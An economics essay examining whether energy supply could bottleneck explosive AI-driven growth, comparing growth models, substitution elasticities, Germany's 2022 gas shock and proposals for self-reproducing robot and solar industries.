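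Murphy's buyer would also drive the price of energy up sharply by trying to buy all of it. Energy can be a small share of spending because its price is low at the current level of use. Food has fallen from most of household spending to a small part of it in rich countries, yet nobody has been able to buy up the whole supply. A small cost share doesn't imply that an input is unimportant or that growth is impossible.

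The economists have the better argument about whether such growth is possible in principle, but their examples do not show that it could happen at 30% a year. Slower ships save a limited amount of fuel, and the extra ships take steel to build. Better medicines and software could add value for much longer, but the energy-free part of the economy has never grown at anything like 39% a year. Murphy's argument concerns a limit that ordinary growth would take centuries to reach. If energy supply grew by only 3% a year, explosive growth would raise the same question within a decade.

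### Why GDP and physical output could diverge

Measured growth depends on prices as well as quantities. Statistical agencies weight the growth of each product by its share of spending and update these weights as prices change. Suppose people spend half their money on machine-made goods and half on services from other people. If the quantity of goods doubles in a year and services stay the same, output rises by 50%. If goods then become so cheap that they account for only 10% of spending, doubling them again adds just 10% to output. The second doubling still takes twice as much additional energy as the first, unless efficiency has improved.

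Binder expects human services to become expensive relative to goods in this way, which economists call cost disease. Early in the boom, the prices of goods might instead rise as investors competed for machinery. Later, an automated economy could double its factories, robots and power plants each year while its measured GDP grew much more slowly. Energy use would then rise faster than GDP, reversing the usual decline in energy intensity.

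If AI mainly improved quality, better drugs, designs and software might push measured growth above 30% with little additional energy, provided that statisticians captured the improvement and people valued it enough. That would meet Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth, but it would not produce the yearly doubling of physical output that Binder forecasts. That doubling would need either a rapidly growing energy supply or physical goods that took far less energy to make.

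## How do models of AI-driven growth treat energy?

The standard models that predict explosive growth include capital, labour and technology but not energy, so they assume that power supply will expand along with other machinery. Other models treat energy as a resource in fixed supply, as a ceiling on computing, or as an industry that investors have to build. With the same robots and saving rate, growth can hold steady in one of these models and fade within a few years in another.

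### Energy left out or counted as capital

Davidson lists the typical inputs of a growth model as capital, labour, technology and human capital, meaning skills and experience. Most projections of world output to 2100 take labour and technology from outside the model, for example from United Nations population forecasts. Capital is the input they explain, with the equation

dK/dt = sY − δK

where Y is output, s is the share of it that people invest, and δ is the rate at which machines wear out.

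Under full automation, capital can drive growth on its own. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models of this kind and start with the simplest:

Y = AK + BL

Here K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers, B is what each worker produces, and A is the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. Once machines do nearly all the work, output grows at a continuous rate of sA − δ, where s is the share of output that goes into new machines and δ is the rate at which machines wear out. If A is 1.5, s is one fifth and wear is negligible, the growth rate is 0.30 per year, or 35% annually, and it never slows. If technology also raises A, growth keeps accelerating.

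This equation has no term for energy, but A can include its cost. Suppose each $30,000 robot needs a $10,000 share of a power plant. The same investment then buys a quarter fewer robots, and annual growth falls from 35% to 25% and stays there.

Erdil and Besiroglu include electricity in the cost of an AI worker. They allow $30,000 for three years of electricity to run Nvidia's H100, a chip that itself costs $30,000. The chip draws about 700 watts, or 18,400 kilowatt-hours over three years, so they allow $1.63 per kilowatt-hour, more than ten times an ordinary industrial price. Their result could therefore hold even if electricity were very expensive, but it might not hold in a shortage, because buyers in the model can get as much power as they want at that price. If builders could add only a limited number of gigawatts a year, the price would rise until some of the robots and chips stood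 idle.

### Energy as a fixed factor

The opposite approach is to make energy a non-accumulable factor, F:

Y = K^(1−a) F^a

In a competitive market, the exponent a is the share of income that goes to the owners of F. Leaving out wear, capital grows at the rate

sY/K = s(F/K)^a

If F grew as fast as K, F/K would stay constant and growth would be steady. With F fixed, F/K falls as capital accumulates. Each doubling of capital lowers the growth rate by about 3% of its value if a is 5%, and by 19% if a is 30%. If capital starts out growing at rate g, its growth rate after t years is g/(1 + agt), and output grows at (1 − a) times that rate.

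The table applies this formula to an economy whose output starts out growing at a continuous rate of 0.40 per year, or 49% annually.

| Share of the fixed factor (a) | Years until growth falls below 30% | Output by then (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 3,100 |
| 10% | 12 | 45 |
| 30% | 3 | 2.7 |

A fixed factor with a small share therefore slows growth very gradually. Growth still falls towards zero, and wear on machines would eventually stop it altogether.

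Better technology changes this result. Trammell and Korinek, following the economist Robin Hanson, multiply the production function by a technology level A, which here raises the output of all inputs together. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, so the growth rates must satisfy

g_Y = g_A + (1−a) g_Y, which gives g_Y = g_A / a

With a resource share of 5%, output grows twenty times as fast as technology. In rich countries, technology has raised output per worker by about 2% a year, which corresponds to growth in technology (A) of about 1.3% a year because labour receives about two-thirds of income. Twenty times 1.3% is a continuous rate of 0.27 per year, just above the explosive threshold. So in this model an automated economy could sustain explosive growth on a fixed supply of natural resources, even if technology improved no faster than it does now.

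That result applies to the very long run. If machines wear out at 6.5% a year, an economy starting below the long-run growth rate would need more than 40 years to close half the gap. In the first decades after automation, growth would depend much more on the saving rate and the cost of machines than on g_A/a.

In practice, energy supply can grow. If F grows at rate g_F, long-run growth becomes g_F + g_A/a. As the sceptics argue, without technical progress the economy ends up growing at the same rate as its energy supply, however small the share a. The share only determines how long the economy takes to reach that rate. Judging by the table, this could take from a few years to several decades.

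Trammell and Korinek chose 5% because natural resources earn less than that share of income today, and their share is not noticeably rising. They consider a hard resource limit unlikely in the foreseeable future. Sunlight brings more than 5,000 times as much energy to the Earth's surface as the world uses, and rare-earth metals occur in low concentrations throughout the crust, so an economy with enough energy could mine and refine them. But they think assuming no drag at all is too optimistic.

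The 5% figure may understate the drag on growth for two reasons. First, it measures what the owners of natural resources earn, whereas much of an electricity bill pays for power plants and cables. It is reasonable for sunlight or fuel in the ground, but would be too low if power plants themselves were slow to build. Second, the equation keeps the share constant however scarce the resource becomes, which assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly one. If the elasticity is lower, the resource's share of income rises towards 100% as machines multiply, and growth stalls much sooner.

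Erdil and Besiroglu reach a more optimistic result by letting investment speed up research. They use an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that technology improves by about 0.32% for every 1% increase in research effort. Growth then accelerates as long as fixed factors together earn less than 32% of income, and they now earn 5%. The threshold also depends on their share staying constant as resources become scarce.

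### Energy as a limit on computing

*GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, simulates how investment in chips and AI research automates work and raises output. Users can include a fixed factor such as land or natural resources with an exponent of up to 0.3, but the default exponent is zero. By default, then, energy limits only computing. Chips turn electricity into heat, and the Earth can shed only so much extra heat without warming up. The model represents this with

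usable computing = Q / (1 + Q/C)

where Q is the number of operations that all installed chips could perform in a year and C is the physical limit. When Q is 1% of C, the economy loses about 1% of its computing. When Q equals C, it loses half, and usable computing can never exceed C.

The default value of C is 2 × 10^38 operations a year. It is based on the assumptions that computing can use 1% of the energy the Earth gives off, or about 50,000 exajoules a year, and that chips reach the estimated efficiency limit of current technology. This energy budget is 100 times the model's figure for the world's present energy use, about 500 exajoules a year. The lowest setting limits computing to those 500 exajoules and is based on less efficient chips.

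| Setting | Energy for computing, exajoules a year | Limit, operations a year | AI workers at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 8.6 × 10^34 | 86 billion |
| Default | 50,000 | 2 × 10^38 | 200 trillion |
| High | 5,000,000 | 5 × 10^41 | 500 quadrillion |

The last column divides each limit by 10^24 operations a year, the default computing requirement for one worker on the hardest tasks. Better software could multiply these numbers by up to 10,000 at default settings.

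With the default limit, energy has almost no effect on the early decades of a projection. *GATE* starts in 2025 with about 10^28 operations a year available for running AI, and that amount would have to double more than 27 times before the limit reduced it by 1%. The low setting, which allows 24 times as many AI workers as there are human workers today, could matter much sooner. A workforce growing by 30% a year would reach that number in 12 years.

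Once the limit takes hold, it slows growth far more than a scarce natural resource with a 5% share would, because the number of AI workers can then rise only through better software. AI labour becomes the fixed factor, with an exponent of 0.65 at default settings. If software also stopped improving, the formula for a fixed factor implies that growth would fall from 49% to below 30% in less than a year.

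The main weakness of this approach is that it doesn't limit energy use along the way. An H100 performs about 1.4 trillion operations per joule. At that efficiency, computing could take the world's entire energy supply while Q was still less than a hundred-thousandth of the default limit, and the equation would remove almost nothing. Chips will no doubt improve, but the model includes no test of whether they improve fast enough for the available electricity.

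*GATE* makes rapid expansion expensive. At default settings, expanding the stock of chips by 30% within a year costs 2.3 times the normal price per chip, and doubling it costs ten times the normal price. These costs reflect the chip industry, where a new factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. Power plants and grid connections can take longer, and the model's documentation lists electricity supply as a constraint to add in future versions.

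### Energy as an industry that has to be built

A fourth approach treats power plants as capital with their own costs, inputs and construction times. Calculations based on input-output tables do this by counting the steel, machinery and electricity needed to build each new plant. The simple capital model can include the cost of a power plant, as in the robot example, but it leaves out the time the plant takes to build.

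Erdil and Besiroglu add a delay between saving and productive investment, although they apply it to all capital and not to energy in particular. In their model, actual investment I gradually catches up with the amount saved:

dK/dt = I

dI/dt = (sY − I)/τ

Y = AK

Here τ is the average delay in years. These equations have a steady growth rate g, given by

g(1 + gτ) = sA

Growth is sA when there is no delay. A delay means the economy has to commit more resources now for machines that will arrive later, when the economy is larger.

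Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that delays of a few years reduce growth by a constant factor, to about 60% of its original rate in one example. They say this effect can safely be ignored, but their own figures suggest otherwise. They set A at 2/3 per year, but in their main calculation, saving a fifth of output produces growth of 0.30 per year, which implies an A of 1.5. They seem to have inverted the number, so the table uses 1.5.

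| Average delay, years | Annual growth when a fifth of output is saved | Saving rate needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 17% |
| 1 | 27% | 22% |
| 2 | 23% | 27% |
| 3 | 21% | 31% |
| 5 | 18% | 40% |
| 10 | 14% | 63% |

A one-year delay takes growth in the central example below the explosive threshold. However, a higher saving rate can make up for quite long delays. With a five-year delay, 30% growth is still possible if the economy saves 40% of its output, a rate some East Asian countries have reached.

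The effect is smaller if only power plants are slow to build. If they make up a quarter of all capital and take five years on average, while everything else is ready at once, growth falls from 35% to 26%. It would fall to 18% if all capital took five years on average. Using one average delay for all capital could therefore greatly overstate or understate the problem, which is a good reason to model energy separately.

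These figures describe an economy that has been growing fast long enough for investors to have ordered power plants well ahead of need. With 30% growth and a fixed five-year lag, they would have to order 3.7 times as much capacity each year as they completed. At the start of an automation boom, the plants opening would be those that investors ordered when they still expected ordinary growth. For the first few years, the economy would have to rely on those plants, on efficiency, and on whatever sources it could build faster. Steady-state equations leave out this early shortage, which may be the most serious one.

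### Is an energy bottleneck unlikely?

Erdil and Besiroglu call it "unlikely" that a bottleneck would prevent explosive growth, by which they mean a probability of 10% to 33%. They argue, in part, that resource limits leave enough room for explosive growth if the switch from human to machine labour takes no more than two decades.

The argument starts from an estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold. Land is a tighter limit, because towns and other built-up areas already cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. They could therefore expand 67-fold, which is rounded to a factor of 100. If resource use rises in proportion to output, the economy can also grow about a hundredfold. The faster automation brings the economy to that size, the higher its growth rate during the expansion.

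A hundredfold rise over 20 years is roughly consistent with explosive growth. It averages 26% a year, and an average of 30% would require the transition to take 17.5 years or less. But the paper's definition of explosive growth requires only a single year above 30%, and growth is unlikely to be steady. The paper argues elsewhere that most of it would come near the end of the transition, because the last tasks done by people limit the output of all the others until machines take them over.

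Energy supply would have to grow faster if most of the economic growth came late. If the last tenfold increase in output came within five years, energy supply would have to grow by 58% a year under the paper's assumption of constant efficiency.

The land estimate is generous because it allows buildings to cover every farm and forest. If they could cover only a tenth of habitable land, there would be room for less than sevenfold growth, or about seven years at 30% a year. Taller buildings and more output per hectare would relax that limit. The energy estimate is less sensitive. Elsewhere in the paper, Erdil and Besiroglu put human energy use at 0.01% of incoming sunlight rather than the roughly 0.1% implied here, but that tenfold difference adds only about nine years of explosive growth.

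A more serious gap is that an economy with room to expand may still be unable to expand quickly. As evidence that capital could grow fast enough, Erdil and Besiroglu cite China, which sustained growth of around 10% a year and reached about 15% in its best years. They say explosive growth requires only doubling that 15%, with AI to help. This comparison is fair for a single year, but over a decade the world economy would have to grow at three times China's sustained rate, without richer countries to supply technology and buy exports.

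They name energy as a possible bottleneck, but later list it with capital and computing as an input that investment can increase. None of their equations includes a separate cost or construction lag for power plants, so their probability of 10% to 33% is a judgement about bottlenecks in general. They also accept that growth might speed up only briefly, without reaching 30%.

### Which results depend on the choice of model?

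The largest differences concern how long rapid growth lasts. The table compares the four approaches when technology does not improve.

| Treatment of energy | Key equation | Long-run growth | Effect of a higher saving rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of capital | Y = AK | sA − δ | Permanently faster growth |
| Fixed factor | Y = K^(1−a) F^a | Falls to zero | Faster growth for a time |
| Limit on computing | Usable computing = Q/(1 + Q/C) | Unaffected at first, then falls towards zero | Reaches the limit sooner |
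| Industry with a construction lag | g(1 + gτ) = sA | g, steady but below sA | Permanently faster growth, with a smaller gain |

The approaches differ less on whether growth could pass 30% at all. In each, cheap machines and high saving can produce a surge, although a construction lag could delay it and a large enough share for the fixed factor could end it early.

Technical progress widens the differences. When energy is part of capital, steady progress in A makes growth accelerate without end. In Trammell and Korinek's version with a fixed factor, the same progress yields a constant growth rate, though possibly a very high one. *GATE* holds technology outside AI constant. Its documentation says that letting research raise productivity across the economy could make growth accelerate without bound, and that such a version would probably need explicit limits on energy, heat and raw materials.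 Leaving out energy therefore matters most in the models that predict the fastest growth.

Wages in these models also depend on whether natural resources are treated as a fixed factor of production. Trammell and Korinek find that without a fixed factor, wages keep rising as long as some technical progress makes workers more productive, even when robots can replace them completely. With a fixed factor, wages stagnate in the long run even if progress helps workers and machines equally, and they fall if robots are perfect substitutes for workers and progress helps only the robots.

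## How much would scarce energy slow growth?

After ten years, scarce energy could leave a fast-growing economy's output about a tenth or about four-fifths lower than it would otherwise be, depending on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily other inputs can replace energy. The models in which a fixed factor only gradually slows growth assume an elasticity of one. American data suggest that this elasticity is close to zero for energy in the short run and rises over years and decades, as people replace equipment and invent ways to save energy.

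### Why a small cost share can mislead

If energy makes up 5% of costs, using 1% less of it lowers output by about 0.05%. Economists call this Hulten's theorem. It works because firms keep buying energy until the last unit adds only as much to output as it costs. The rule is accurate only for small changes, because in a larger shortage firms give up the least valuable uses first and then more valuable ones, so each further cut lowers output by more than the one before.

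EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* compares American electricity production with Walmart. Each has sales worth roughly 3% of GDP, so Hulten's theorem implies that a 10% cut in either would reduce output by the same amount. But the electricity cut would do more damage, because most electrical equipment has no other power source, while Walmart's customers could shop elsewhere. A shortage of electricity would also reduce output more than an equally large surplus would raise it.

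Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, extended the theorem to large shocks. For energy, their approach gives

Δ log Y ≈ s × Δ log E + ½ × Δs × Δ log E

where Y is output, E is energy, s is energy's cost share before the shock and Δs is the change in that share. The formula amounts to using the average of the cost shares before and after. When an input is hard to replace, a shortage drives its price up so far that its share rises, and the loss is larger than the original share implied. This correction almost triples the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks. Baqaee and Farhi also simulated large cuts to one industry at a time. Cutting oil and gas lowered GDP the most, even though it is not the largest industry, as Marginal Revolution's *In Understanding Business Fluctuations Not all GDP is Equal* (2017) reports.

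### A worked example

Economists often represent limited substitution with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [aE^ρ + (1 − a)X^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here X stands for all inputs other than energy, a is energy's starting cost share and σ is the elasticity of substitution. All quantities start at 1. If energy doubles in price relative to other inputs, firms cut the energy they use per unit of other inputs by 50% when σ is 1, by 29% when σ is 0.5 and by 13% when σ is 0.2. When σ is 1, the function becomes the fixed-factor equation used earlier, Y = X^(1−a) E^a.

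Suppose energy starts at 5% of costs and its supply grows by 3% a year, while all other inputs grow by 30%. After ten years, the economy has 1.34 times as much energy and 13.8 times as much of every other input.

| Elasticity | Output after ten years (start = 1) | Energy's cost share | Output growth in the tenth year | Energy price relative to output (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.3 | 5% | 28% | 9 |
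| 0.5 | 9.4 | 35% | 21% | 49 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 99.8% | 3% | 42 |

With an elasticity of 0.2, growth is still 28% in the first year. It falls to 14% in the fourth year and 9% in the fifth, when energy takes 85% of all spending. So energy's 5% share of costs at the start of a boom is almost no use for predicting how much energy will matter a few years later.

When the elasticity is below one, output also has a ceiling that depends on energy alone. However many machines the economy has, output cannot exceed

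(1/a)^(σ/(1−σ)) × E

With a starting share of 5%, the ceiling is 20 times E at an elasticity of 0.5 and 2.1 times E at 0.2. By the tenth year, the economy with an elasticity of 0.2 has practically reached its ceiling and can then grow only as fast as its energy supply. The economy with an elasticity of 0.5 has reached about a third of its ceiling, so it still has years of fairly fast growth left.

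The example ignores the fact that lower output would reduce investment. An economy whose output has risen 2.8-fold could hardly build 13.8 times as many machines, and nobody would want to if most would stand idle. At an elasticity of 0.2, this omission hardly changes the result, because halving all inputs other than energy in the tenth year would lower output by less than 1%. At 0.5, halving them would lower output by 39%, so the figure of 9.4 is probably too high. The example also assumes that energy growth stays at 3% however high the price goes, and optimists dispute that assumption.

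### How easily can other inputs replace energy?

Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, estimated the elasticity by fitting a constant-elasticity function to aggregate American data, with fossil energy as one input and a combination of capital and labour as the other. They found a very low elasticity in the short run, meaning that when fuel prices jump, firms and households keep using nearly as much fuel and pay more for it.

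Over longer periods the economy adapts through technology. Hassler and colleagues found that energy-saving technology began to improve much faster after the 1970s oil shocks. In a working-paper version, *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity* (2019), they estimated that as fossil fuels became scarcer, energy's share of income would eventually rise to a little below 10% if researchers responded by working on energy saving, and to 100% if they did not.

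This result supports the optimists, but it describes adjustment over decades. With an elasticity near zero, output grows by only about 5% a year if energy supply grows by 3% and efficiency improves at its recent rate of 2%. Developing energy-saving technology may also slow other kinds of progress. *Energy-Saving Technical Change* (2012), the first version of Hassler and colleagues' paper, found that when technology for saving energy improved faster, technology for saving capital and labour tended to improve more slowly. Automated research might ease that trade-off by increasing the total amount of research.

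The elasticity also rises with time because equipment is replaced slowly. Casey (2017) built a "putty-clay" model to match both the short-run and the long-run response in American energy data. In such models, designers can choose how much energy a new machine will need, but its owner cannot change that afterwards. Energy use therefore responds to prices only as old machines wear out. An economy growing by 30% a year would have mostly new machines, so it could adjust faster than today's economy. It would also have to adjust much further, since its energy per unit of other inputs would fall by 21% every year.

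Engineers tend to see less room for substitution than economists do, and both can be right. A single factory may need a fixed amount of gas per tonne of product, but the economy can use less gas by buying more from factories that need less of it. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that firms with no ability to substitute can add up to an economy with an elasticity of substitution of one. That is a theoretical possibility. The American estimates cover the whole economy, so they already include such shifts between firms, and they are still very low in the short run.

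### Germany's loss of Russian gas

Germany's loss of Russian gas in 2022 was a rare test of how much scarce energy slows growth. Russia had supplied 55% of Germany's gas before it cut deliveries sharply in June and stopped the main pipeline at the end of August. Before the cutoff, one group of economists forecast that output would be 1% to 3% lower in the first year than if Russian gas had kept flowing. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations forecast losses of 6% to 12%. The chief executive of the chemical company BASF warned of the worst crisis since the Second World War.

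*The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) uses the constant-elasticity function to explain the disagreement. Gas was about 1% of German spending. If gas use falls by 20% and nothing can replace it, output also falls by 20%, however small the share. With an elasticity of just 0.05 the loss is 2.7%, and with an elasticity of 1 it is 0.2%, so a small amount of substitution avoids most of the loss. At an elasticity of 0.05, the loss rises to 4.5% if the starting share is 2%, and it would be about 7.5% at 5%, the share of energy in the worked example.

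The outcome was close to the lower forecast. Between July 2022 and March 2023, Germany used about 20% less gas than in the same months of earlier years, with cuts of 26% in industry and 17% in households. GDP grew by almost 2% in 2022, fell by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. These figures don't measure the loss directly, because nobody knows how the economy would have done with Russian gas. But a loss of 12% would imply that Germany would otherwise have grown by about 12%, which Moll and colleagues call absurd. They had helped produce the lower forecast, so they had a stake in this assessment, but the higher forecasts are hard to reconcile with the GDP figures.

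The damage also did not spread along supply chains as industry leaders had feared. Production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and paper fell by nearly 20%, while other industries produced only slightly less. Some firms made adjustments that engineers might have ruled out at short notice, such as switching a glass furnace from gas to fuel oil.

Gas rose from about 1% to 4% of German spending. In the simple function, a fourfold rise in the share when gas use falls by a fifth corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.13. This figure is rough because gas prices had begun to climb a year before the cutoff. If the same elasticity applied to all energy in the worked example, output would only double in ten years.

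Germany also had ways to adjust that the world would lack in a global energy shortage. The lost Russian gas equalled 41% of earlier consumption, and extra imports from other countries replaced 33 percentage points of that. German firms also bought energy-intensive products such as ammonia from abroad instead of making them. The world cannot import energy, and energy is harder to replace than gas, since coal and oil can replace gas in some uses. Germany also had to cut its gas use by a fifth only once, whereas in the worked example energy falls behind other inputs by about that much every year.

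Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agreed that the forecast had been right but added that good policy was key to the result. Such forecasts depend on high prices reaching users and giving them a reason to save energy. A government that capped energy prices during an automation boom would weaken that incentive, and the loss of output could be larger than one would estimate from the elasticity.

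### Weak links after full automation

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the same mathematics to tasks instead of inputs. In their model, production requires many tasks that cannot easily replace one another, with an elasticity of 0.3. The tasks that improve most slowly, which they call weak links, hold back all the rest. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of costs, output would rise only by a factor of

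(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up 2% of GDP, and an unlimited supply of it would raise output by about 1%. Cognitive work makes up an estimated third of GDP, and unlimited machine labour for all of it would raise output by less than a fifth.

The same formula gives the energy ceiling in the worked example. If energy made up 5% of costs, the elasticity were 0.3, and everything except energy became unlimited, output would rise 3.6-fold and then stop rising until energy supply grew. Jones and Tonetti get the same factor when machines take over 95% of tasks and people must always do the other 5%.

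They support a low elasticity with evidence from computing, the opposite case to scarce energy. Computers' share of American income fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even as computing power became vastly more abundant, according to an earlier draft by Jones and Tonetti. Value shifts from abundant inputs to the scarce ones that hold production back. The computing evidence supports this general pattern but is little help in estimating the exact elasticity for energy.

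Jones and Tonetti use the model to simulate future growth. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines in every industry improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. The figure is 13% in an updated simulation presented about a month later in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026). In this faster scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 if machines eventually take over every task. These dates are uncertain, partly because Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each decade.

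Energy is not a separate input in their model, so growth explodes once the last human task is automated. Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes the slow timetable. Its author expects robots capable of general human labour by about 2030 and growth of at least 30% by 2040. The remaining weak links would then mostly be things like energy. The post argues that the elasticity "ceases to matter" once human labour is no longer the weak link.

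That would be true only if every remaining input could grow as fast as the machines. The formula works the same way whether the slow input is nurses or power stations. Full automation changes how fast the slow input can grow, because robots can build power stations, whereas in these models nothing can make the human population grow by 30% a year. Jones and Tonetti's slow timetable therefore gives little reason to expect slow growth after full automation, but their formula shows how much growth would be lost if energy supply still grew slowly.

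### Would high prices draw in enough investment?

The main reply to the worked example is that energy supply would grow faster than 3% if prices rose 40-fold. At an elasticity of 0.2, the price of energy relative to other goods would rise nearly eightfold within two years and 16-fold within three. Power sources that are far too expensive today would become profitable, and investors would move robots and materials from industries where they stood idle into building energy supply.

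The table shows output after ten years if that investment raised energy growth, with all other inputs still growing by 30% a year.

| Energy growth per year | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.3 | 9.4 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 12.7 | 11.3 | 5.5 |
| 20% | 13.2 | 13.0 | 11.3 |
| 30% | 13.8 | 13.8 | 13.8 |

If energy supply grew by 20% a year, the economy would get most of the way to explosive growth over the decade, even with very limited substitution. At 10% a year, close to what China achieved with electricity, the outcome depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution. Energy supply can therefore grow more slowly than output, but it must still grow several times faster than it ever has worldwide.

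High prices can bring this about only if investment can increase the scarce part of the energy system. High prices pay for more power plants if those are scarce, but if the shortage is of fuel, land or permits in fixed supply, they mostly enrich the owners. Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *AI Needs More Abundant Power Supplies to Keep Driving Economic Growth*, make a similar distinction for the current data-centre boom. Electricity prices rise only a little if supply responds readily to demand, but they could rise steeply if it responds slowly, possibly curbing the growth of the AI industry.

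New supply also has to arrive quickly. At an elasticity of 0.2, growth in the worked example has halved by the fourth year, so a plant that takes five years to build would help in time only if investors had ordered it before the boom. Bogmans and colleagues note that uncertainty about how much electricity AI will need may delay energy investment.

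## Why might energy infrastructure reproduce itself?

Energy infrastructure could reproduce itself if robots did all the work of building it, because existing power plants could then power the mines and factories that make more plants and more robots. Energy supply would grow along with the industry that uses it. Proponents estimate that such an industry could double in about a year at first, and in months or weeks later.

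Machines could reproduce as a group, so no robot would have to build a copy of itself alone. Excavators would dig ore, smelters would turn it into metal, and factories would turn the metal into solar panels, cables, lorries and robots, which would help build more mines, smelters and factories. The system has reproduced itself once it has made another of every machine it contains. Industry can already make nearly all of its own machines, but it still needs people for many of the steps.

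### Hanson's growth model

An early economic model of this kind came from Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). It adapts a standard production function:

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

Here L is the labour of people and of machines that can replace them, M is ordinary computers, K is all other capital and A is technology. Computer prices halve every two years. While people do the work, the economy grows by 4.3% a year. Once machines can do it, the economy grows by 57% a year (a continuous rate of 0.45), and output doubles every 18 months. If people keep jobs worth 5% of output, doubling takes 27 months.

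Most of this speed-up comes from computers getting cheaper. Hanson cautiously assumed diminishing returns, so doubling all capital, computers and labour raises output by only 71%. If computer prices stopped falling, his formula would give growth of just 4.3% even under full automation. In a variant where technology improves with production experience, growth is much faster, and it accelerates without limit once human labour's share falls from 25% to 24%.

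The model has no separate term for energy. Power plants are part of capital, K, and Hanson assumed that an economy can produce any kind of capital instantly. The stock of computers grows 2.2-fold a year. If each unit of computing kept drawing the same power, electricity use by computers would rise a thousandfold within nine years.

Hanson put the argument more simply in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He wrote that factories can double physical capital within weeks or months, so the economy might double every month or so if something could substitute for workers. Doubling monthly would multiply output about 4,000-fold in a year.

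### From car factories to robot factories

In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the independent researcher Carl Shulman described how the expansion might start. The world makes only a few hundred thousand industrial robots a year, but more than 60 million cars. Shulman calculated that if car factories switched to making robots and produced the same total mass of machinery, they could make a billion human-sized robots a year. AI systems would direct human workers through phones and headsets until there were enough robots to replace the workers.

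If factories made a billion robots a year and each drew one kilowatt, one year's output would add a terawatt of demand, more than three times the growth in the world's total energy supply in 2025. Car factories can switch to making robots, but the power that existing stations generate is already in use.

Shulman estimated the doubling time from the cost of robots and the value of the work they could do. A $50,000 robot that did a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of work a year would pay for itself in months. However, that price normally spreads the cost of the factory over about ten years of production. An economy that doubled every year would need a new factory for each year's additional production, so the capital cost per robot could rise tenfold. Shulman expected mass production, better designs and the end of most wages to offset this increase. He concluded that robots and their supporting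 industry could double in less than a year, and eventually in months.

Shulman applied the same reasoning to energy the following year, in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. The best solar panels have an energy payback time of under a year, and for thin-film panels in equatorial deserts it can be about two-thirds of a year. Rapid expansion lengthens the payback time, because standard estimates spread the energy used to build a panel factory over many years of production. But Shulman thought another tenfold improvement was likely, and that energy supply could then double in about a month. He pointed out that the price of solar panels had fallen from about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s to around $1.

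Lower panel prices are weak evidence of lower embodied energy, since a fall in wages or profits can make a panel cheaper without reducing the energy needed to make it. The best metal plants could save at most about half their energy, so most of a tenfold saving would have to come from lighter panels. Shulman partly allowed for this by suggesting that manufacturers could accept shorter-lived panels in return for lower initial costs.

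### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson and Rose Hadshar, set out the argument in three stages:

- **AI-directed human labour.** AI systems tell workers what to do and reorganise their firms. Physical output rises about tenfold, because each worker produces twice as much, better management triples output, and office workers moving to manual jobs double the manual workforce.
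- **Autonomous robot factories.** Robots replace human manual labour and build more robots and factories. The number of robots doubles in about a year at first.
- **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines build a wide range of structures, and the amount of physical labour might double in days or weeks.

The tenfold gain in the first stage assumes that materials, machines and energy keep up. Better instructions could help workers waste less energy, but they could not make a power station produce ten times as much electricity.

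### Why the first doubling might take a year

Davidson and Hadshar estimated the first doubling time of the robot population in two ways, assuming today's physical technology and unlimited AI labour to run it. The method they trust more compares the value of a factory's capital with the value it adds each year:

doubling time ≈ value of capital / value added per year

American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of capital (printed as billions in the note, evidently by mistake). At that rate, they would take about two years to produce value equal to their capital. If new machines could start work at once and help build the next ones, compounding would shorten the doubling time to 1.4 years. But complex factories often take more than a year to build, and human labour accounts for about half the cost of making physical capital. Davidson and Hadshar expect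 round-the-clock operation to make up for the labour cost, and better management by AI to shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They therefore estimate a doubling time of a year or less.

The other method starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and an American manual worker who earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and twice as productively would earn $240,000 a year, enough to pay for itself in five months. The need for new factories raises this to between one and two years, for the reason Shulman gave and because building them in weeks would be very expensive. Replacing the human engineers and managers who design and oversee production could halve that time. The note's appendix gives a more cautious final estimate, with an initial doubling time "on the order of a few years".

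Neither calculation accounts properly for energy. Manufacturers buy electricity and ore from other industries, whose power plants and mines are not part of the $5.4 trillion. A self-reproducing economy would have to build those too, which takes a lot of capital. Binder's later estimate from input-output tables includes them and is still roughly a year.

The number of robots could also double many times before their energy use mattered. Manufacturers have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots so far, which would draw about 0.1 gigawatts at one kilowatt each. After 13 doublings, their power use would equal nearly a quarter of today's electricity demand, but after only three more it would be almost twice today's demand. Rapid early growth in robots would therefore be weak evidence that energy supply could keep pace later.

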